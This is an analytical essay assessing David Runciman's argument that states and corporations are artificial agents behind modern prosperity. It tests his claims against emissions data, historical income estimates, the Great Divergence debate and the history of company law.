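Climate change is Runciman's main example in the interview. He says 100 corporations are responsible, directly or more often indirectly, for roughly 70 per cent of carbon emissions, but adds that he is not sure how accurate the figure is. It seems to come from CDP's *New report shows just 100 companies are source of over 70%* (2017), which linked 100 fossil fuel producers to 71 per cent of industrial greenhouse gas emissions between 1988 and 2015, a total that left out deforestation and methane from farming. About 90 per cent of the emissions in the database came from customers burning the fuel, so a commuter's exhaust counts towards the company that produced the oil. Full Fact's *Are 100 companies causing 71% of carbon emissions?* (2018) points out that a high figure is not very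 surprising when all 100 are fossil fuel producers.

Runciman remembered the number roughly correctly, but calling the producers "corporations" is misleading. State-owned companies accounted for 59 per cent of the emissions that CDP traced to the 100 producers, and investor-owned companies listed on stock markets for 32 per cent. The state-owned share is larger in the newest figures. InfluenceMap's *Carbon Majors 2024 Data Update* links 166 producers to 80 per cent of the carbon dioxide that fossil fuels and cement released in 2024, and 32 of them to more than half. State-owned companies accounted for about two-thirds of the emissions it traced. The top ten producers were all state-owned, led by Saudi Aramco with 4.3 per cent of the world total. ExxonMobil, the largest investor-owned company, accounted for 1.6 per cent.

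Runciman uses the figure to support his view that companies are easier to change than people's habits. The data partly support him, because so few organisations control so much of the supply. But changing the companies would also require people to change their habits. If Aramco pumped less oil, its customers would have to drive less, switch to electric cars or buy from someone else.

The law has begun to answer Thurlow's complaint that nobody can punish a corporation. Saúl Luciano Lliuya, a Peruvian farmer, sued the German energy company RWE over the danger to his community from melting glaciers. A German court dismissed the case in May 2025 but accepted, as InfluenceMap reports, that companies could in principle be liable for climate damage. To be sued, a company needs only the legal personality that Salomon's company had, not a conscience. Such lawsuits seem less likely to restrain the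 largest producers, since a state that owns an oil company also makes the laws the company must obey at home.

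## The First Singularity and the origins of modern prosperity

Fossil fuels have warmed the planet, but they also powered the greatest rise in living standards in history. In the introduction, Runciman writes that economic growth had been "relatively stagnant for millennia" and then exploded during the past two centuries. Life expectancy more than doubled, and education and leisure stopped being privileges of an elite. He lists the usual names and explanations, including the scientific revolution, the Industrial Revolution, capitalism, globalisation and luck. He does not choose between them, but says that the change is undeniable and that "modern states and corporations facilitated it". He calls this the First Singularity.

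States and corporations might simply have been around while people got richer, or they might have made growth possible, or they might have triggered it. "Facilitated" supports the second claim, as does Runciman's remark that they "helped" to conquer poverty. But on the next page of the introduction, he makes the stronger claim that these human-like machines "effected" the transformation. In his conversation with Lewis, he calls them "the engines of prosperity" and says that powerful states combined with powerful corporations are "usually the trigger for extraordinary economic growth". The blurb for his paperback says that they "have made us richer". The difference matters because a trigger should produce its effect fairly soon, whereas an enabling condition can be in place for a long time before growth follows.

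### How much richer, and when

The best-known estimates of past incomes come from the Maddison Project. According to the Groningen Growth and Development Centre's *The Maddison Project* (2024), average world income per head rose by 1,271 per cent between 1820 and 2020, to nearly fourteen times its earlier level. That is about 1.3 per cent a year, enough to double incomes roughly every 53 years. Incomes cannot have grown this fast for long before 1820. If they had done so since 1620, the average person in 1620 would have lived on a fourteenth of the 1820 income, which is too little to survive on. The project's researchers find pockets of earlier growth, but the world economy as a whole accelerated only after 1820.

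Some countries gained far more than others. The economic historian Peer Vries (2013), in *Escaping poverty*, estimates that the richest countries of the eighteenth century, Britain and the Dutch Republic, had at most about five times the income per head of the poorest. By 2011 the advanced economies as a group had more than sixteen times the income per head of sub-Saharan Africa. In 2010 average income was 76 per cent of the American level in Britain and 16 per cent in China, so the average Briton still had nearly five times the income of the average Chinese person, even after three decades of very fast growth in China.

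Nobody knows how far ahead Britain was in 1700 or 1750. Our World in Data's *GDP per capita*, which publishes the current Maddison figures, warns that no country has full official statistics from before 1900. For earlier periods, researchers mostly estimate incomes indirectly from wages and the size of towns. The database now has close to 2,800 figures for the years before 1820, compared with 158 in Maddison's original, but Deng and O'Brien (2017), in *Why Maddison was Wrong*, argue that the Chinese data are too fragmentary to show when the gap opened. The shortage of data is related to Runciman's subject, because governments tended to start collecting such figures as they built up modern states, so past incomes are often hardest to estimate in the places with the weakest states.

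Life expectancy rose later than income. Our World in Data's *Life expectancy* puts the world average at 32 years in 1900 and 73 in 2023, and reports that it more than doubled in every region. So Runciman is right about the size of the change, but the doubling happened over roughly the last 120 years, not the last two hundred. On his dating, the modern state had existed for well over a century before world growth took off, and for more than two centuries before most people could expect to live past forty. That is a long delay if the state triggered these gains. It is consistent with the weaker claim that the state only made them possible, but then something else must explain their timing.

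### Coal, colonies and the British state

Historians usually compare places, asking why north-western Europe, and Britain first, became rich while China did not. They call the gap that opened the Great Divergence, after Kenneth Pomeranz's 2000 book. In his introduction, Runciman instead writes of "this great transformation", which refers to a change in life over time rather than differences between countries. *The Great Transformation* is also the title of his fifth chapter. But to assess whether states and corporations made growth possible, we have to look at countries that lacked them or had them in another form, so the historians' debate is the best available test of his claim.

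Pomeranz's answer gives institutions little role. According to Reviews in History's *Ten Years of Debate on the Origins of the Great Divergence* (2010), he argues that England and the Yangzi Delta, the richest part of China, had much in common in the mid-eighteenth century, including active markets and households that worked hard to buy small luxuries. Both were also running short of land, which had to supply food, timber, fuel and fibres for cloth. The Chinese coped by putting more labour into each field. Britain escaped the shortage through two windfalls. It had cheap coal within easy reach to replace firewood, and it could use land in the Americas for cotton, sugar and timber.

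The review accepts most of Pomeranz's argument about coal, but doubts that geology and transport costs fully explain why the Chinese left their own large deposits in the ground. It finds his argument about the Americas much less convincing. Until the 1840s, ships from other continents brought Europe mainly luxuries and tropical groceries such as tea and sugar. Cotton was an important exception, but other producers could have grown it. Europe could probably have fed its growing towns until the mid-nineteenth century without massive imports of American food. Japan later caught up with the West despite having few natural resources.

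If Pomeranz is right about coal, luck explains some of what Runciman attributes to human invention. This is consistent with Runciman's account, since he includes luck on his list. The colonial half of the argument supports him more than it first appears to, because European states acquired American land by conquering it and fighting one another for it, not by luck. Planters worked much of that land with enslaved Africans. The cotton industry shows how closely states and companies could be involved in a supposedly private success. The East India Company made Indian cottons fashionable in Britain. Parliament restricted the imports to protect British cloth-makers, and in 1721 it banned most printed cottons. British manufacturers learned to make substitutes, and later in the century they mechanised the work, using fibre from slave plantations.

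Vries gives the state a much larger role. He points out that while Britain was industrialising, its government did almost everything that economics textbooks advise against. Taxes and public debt were very high, the army and navy were extremely expensive, and tariffs kept out foreign goods. Britain was also at war for most of the period between 1688 and 1815. Qing China, by contrast, had a weak state that from the 1780s sometimes could not carry out even basic tasks. Japan, the one Asian country that began to industrialise in the nineteenth century, had a strong state. In *The origins of the Great Divergence*, a review of Vries's book, Branko Milanovic notes the irony that China, with low taxes, a small government and well-connected markets, was closer to Adam Smith's ideal than Britain was.

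This is probably the best historical support for Runciman's argument. China had an ancient state with a trained bureaucracy, so age and bureaucracy alone were not enough. Vries argues that the British state stood out for its capacity to act, which came from the money it could raise and the officials it could send to collect it. That is very close to what Runciman calls superagency. But Vries also writes that hardly any state has ever confined itself to "facilitating" economic life rather than trying to steer it, so Runciman's verb may be too weak for what states attempted. Vries says it is still open to debate how British policies helped growth, or whether they merely failed to prevent it. He is much surer that growth would soon have faded without a steady flow of inventions and better ways of organising work, and he notes that the British state itself did little to produce new technical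 knowledge.

### The right balance

According to Eagleton, Runciman argues that rapid growth followed wherever modern states and corporations appeared, provided that a robust state and an independent civil society balanced each other. Civil society means the businesses, churches, unions and other associations that people run without the government. People lacked freedom and "incentives for enterprise" where the state was too powerful, and "public order and good government" broke down where civil society had the upper hand.

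There is good evidence for something like this in early modern Europe. Vries stresses that no European ruler had a monopoly of power. Kings who wanted money for their wars had to bargain with the people who had it, who could demand privileges in return or take their business to a rival kingdom. If Vries had to name one fundamental cause of the West's rise, it would be this division of power combined with close dealings between those who shared it. But some of those dealings were less balanced than the word "balance" suggests. Privileges for some merchants shut out others, and Vries describes a good deal of collusion between the rich and the powerful, as well as monopolies at the top of the economy, where the ordinary rules of the market hardly applied.

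The condition fits some later cases badly, including South Korea, which Runciman pairs with Denmark as proof that the modern blueprint works in different places. South Korea grew fastest in the 1960s and 1970s under a military ruler, Park Chung-hee, whose government controlled the banks and told the big family conglomerates what to build. China's income has multiplied since 1978 under a party that tolerates no independent rival. Runciman could reply that such growth runs out once a country has to invent things instead of copying them, and South Korea did become a democracy in the late 1980s. But unless he can measure the balance independently of the results, he can always explain a country's success or failure by saying it had or lacked that balance. The condition also greatly weakens his claim that modern states work regardless of people and places, since an independent civil society is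 hard to create by decree.

### Corporations too early and too late

In a 2025 book, Avner Greif, Joel Mokyr and Guido Tabellini give corporations a central role in the origins of modern prosperity. As Stanford FSI's *Two Paths to Prosperity* summarises it, people in eleventh-century China and Europe had similar needs, such as insurance against bad luck, schooling and a way to settle disputes, and the state did little to meet them in either place. The Chinese increasingly relied on clans, while Europeans, whose ties to distant kin were weaker, joined with strangers to form corporations such as guilds, universities and self-governing towns.

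Asian Review of Books' *Two Paths to Prosperity* traces the argument from there to industry. The medieval Church discouraged marriage between relatives, which broke up large kin groups and left families too small to look after themselves. Strangers who joined forces could not count on family loyalty, so they wrote down rules, rights and procedures for delegating authority. Those habits later made business corporations possible in England and Holland. Clans hindered innovation, since labour-saving devices are harder to introduce when they replace relatives. Political division also helped, because writers in trouble could move abroad. The review cites Hobbes, who wrote *Leviathan* in Paris, among others.

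This theory supports Runciman's belief that it matters greatly whether people can form lasting artificial bodies with others they do not know. But it dates the decisive step to the Middle Ages, long before the modern corporation as he defines it. It also weakens his case that replicability is modern, since medieval universities and town laws, like the Roman charters, spread by copying. The theory's weakness is that guilds and universities, if they prepared the way for industry, took some seven centuries to do so. Vries argues that a difference that lasted so long cannot by itself explain a fairly sudden change. Greif, Mokyr and Tabellini, like Runciman, describe a condition for growth but need something else to explain its timing.

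The modern company came too late to have started British industrialisation. Founders could not incorporate by simple registration until 1844, and by then Britain had steam-powered cotton mills and its first railways. Most early manufacturers worked as family firms or partnerships. Richard Arkwright raised the money for his water-powered cotton mill at Cromford, built in 1771, from two partners, and partners in such a firm were liable for all its debts. Joint-stock companies were important mainly where a project cost more than a few partners could afford. They dug many of the canals that carried coal to the factories, and later built the railways, but Parliament created each of these companies by a separate Act.

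So the replicable corporation cannot have triggered growth in the country where modern growth began. It could still have helped growth to continue and spread, because most of the increase in world income since 1820 came after the new company laws, but even this is open to question. *Putting the Corporation in its Place* (2007), by Timothy Guinnane, Ron Harris, Naomi Lamoreaux and Jean-Laurent Rosenthal, compares the legal forms available to businesses in Britain, the United States, France and Germany. It finds that the full corporation did not suit most small and medium-sized firms, which managed with partnerships for much of the nineteenth century. When the law offered a simpler private company with limited liability, as Germany did in 1892, most firms preferred it to the corporation.

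This is a serious objection to the view that large companies with traded shares were the key to growth. It is a weaker objection to Runciman, because a private company, which Salomon's boot business in effect was, is also a legal person. The partnerships are the main difficulty for him. If German and British manufacturers could industrialise with firms that were legally little more than their owners, an economy can develop a great deal before it needs artificial agents in business, though it may still need one in government to enforce the partners' contracts.

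### Who handed over what?

Eagleton objects to the word "we". Runciman writes that we built states and corporations for our own convenience, and Eagleton asks whether "we" includes the millions of Indians who died as a result of British colonialism, or the Native Americans whom European settlers massacred. Others took control of these people's lives rather than being handed it, a process Eagleton calls "a smash-and-grab". He also argues that the liberal state, rather than being an impartial referee, served a particular class by forcing open markets for investors and using coercion to supply them with cheap labour.

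Runciman's introduction lists colonial exploitation, along with global wars and environmental damage, among the horrors that states and corporations can unleash "when they go wrong". But that phrase implies that conquest is a malfunction. When the East India Company seized the revenues of Bengal in the 1760s, it did what its directors and shareholders wanted, and did it well. The people who paid the taxes had neither designed the company nor agreed to it. Eagleton's complaint is therefore justified, because "we made them" is true of only some people, and others first encountered these agents as invaders.

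His point about class also has support from Vries, who writes that early modern Britain protected and helped its capitalists as well as leaving them free to get rich. But this does not show that plunder explains modern growth. Spain and Portugal had vast American empires long before Britain did, and neither industrialised first. Milanovic reads Vries as saying that empire helped the West take off but cannot explain why it did. Colonialism changes our view of who bore the burden of the First Singularity more than our view of what caused it.

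### Was it a singularity?

The blurb for Runciman's book explains what Silicon Valley means by the Singularity and adds, "What no one says is that it happened before." Cosma Shalizi had said so thirteen years earlier in a short blog post, *The Singularity in Our Past Light-Cone* (2010), which argues that the Singularity was the Industrial Revolution and was over by the end of 1918. Shalizi, a statistician, finds in that period the features that futurists expect. Technology grew exponentially and unpredictably, daily life changed beyond recognition, and the old limits of distance and time disappeared. Shalizi also finds a counterpart to the expected inhuman intelligences in the self-regulating market and modern bureaucracies, public or private, which he describes as "vast, inhuman distributed systems" that process information and control people.

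Shalizi calls the idea a "semi-crank pet notion", but it is recognisably Runciman's. Both writers say that the systems are not intelligent in the way people are, and that they keep going with little regard for the individuals inside them. They differ mainly over the market, which Shalizi treats as comparable to bureaucracy. Runciman concentrates on states and corporations, which can sign contracts and declare war. A market can do neither, so it is not an artificial agent in his sense. Yet the market is a strong candidate for the cause of the transformation, and a theory built around agents is likely to understate its role.

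Futurists usually use "singularity" to mean something more specific than a great change in how people live. They expect machines to design ever better machines, so that progress escapes human control. Ruxandra Teslo (2026) says in *Handing over humanity* that this "recursive self-improvement" is what sets the coming singularity apart, and reports that some people in San Francisco think it is only months away.

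The First Singularity also reinforced itself. Richer citizens paid more tax, which funded stronger states, and each invention made others easier. But people had to make the inventions, and world income took about half a century to double. A child born in 1820 could see enormous changes in a lifetime and still have time to get used to them. Nor did states and corporations redesign themselves at an ever faster rate. A company registered today is legally much the same as Salomon's.

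Runciman defines a singularity more loosely than futurists do, as a change after which "the experience of being human" is different because old limits no longer apply. The past two centuries easily meet that definition. He comes closest to the futurists' meaning when he calls states and corporations the "begetters" of AI, because this describes one generation of artificial agents building the next.
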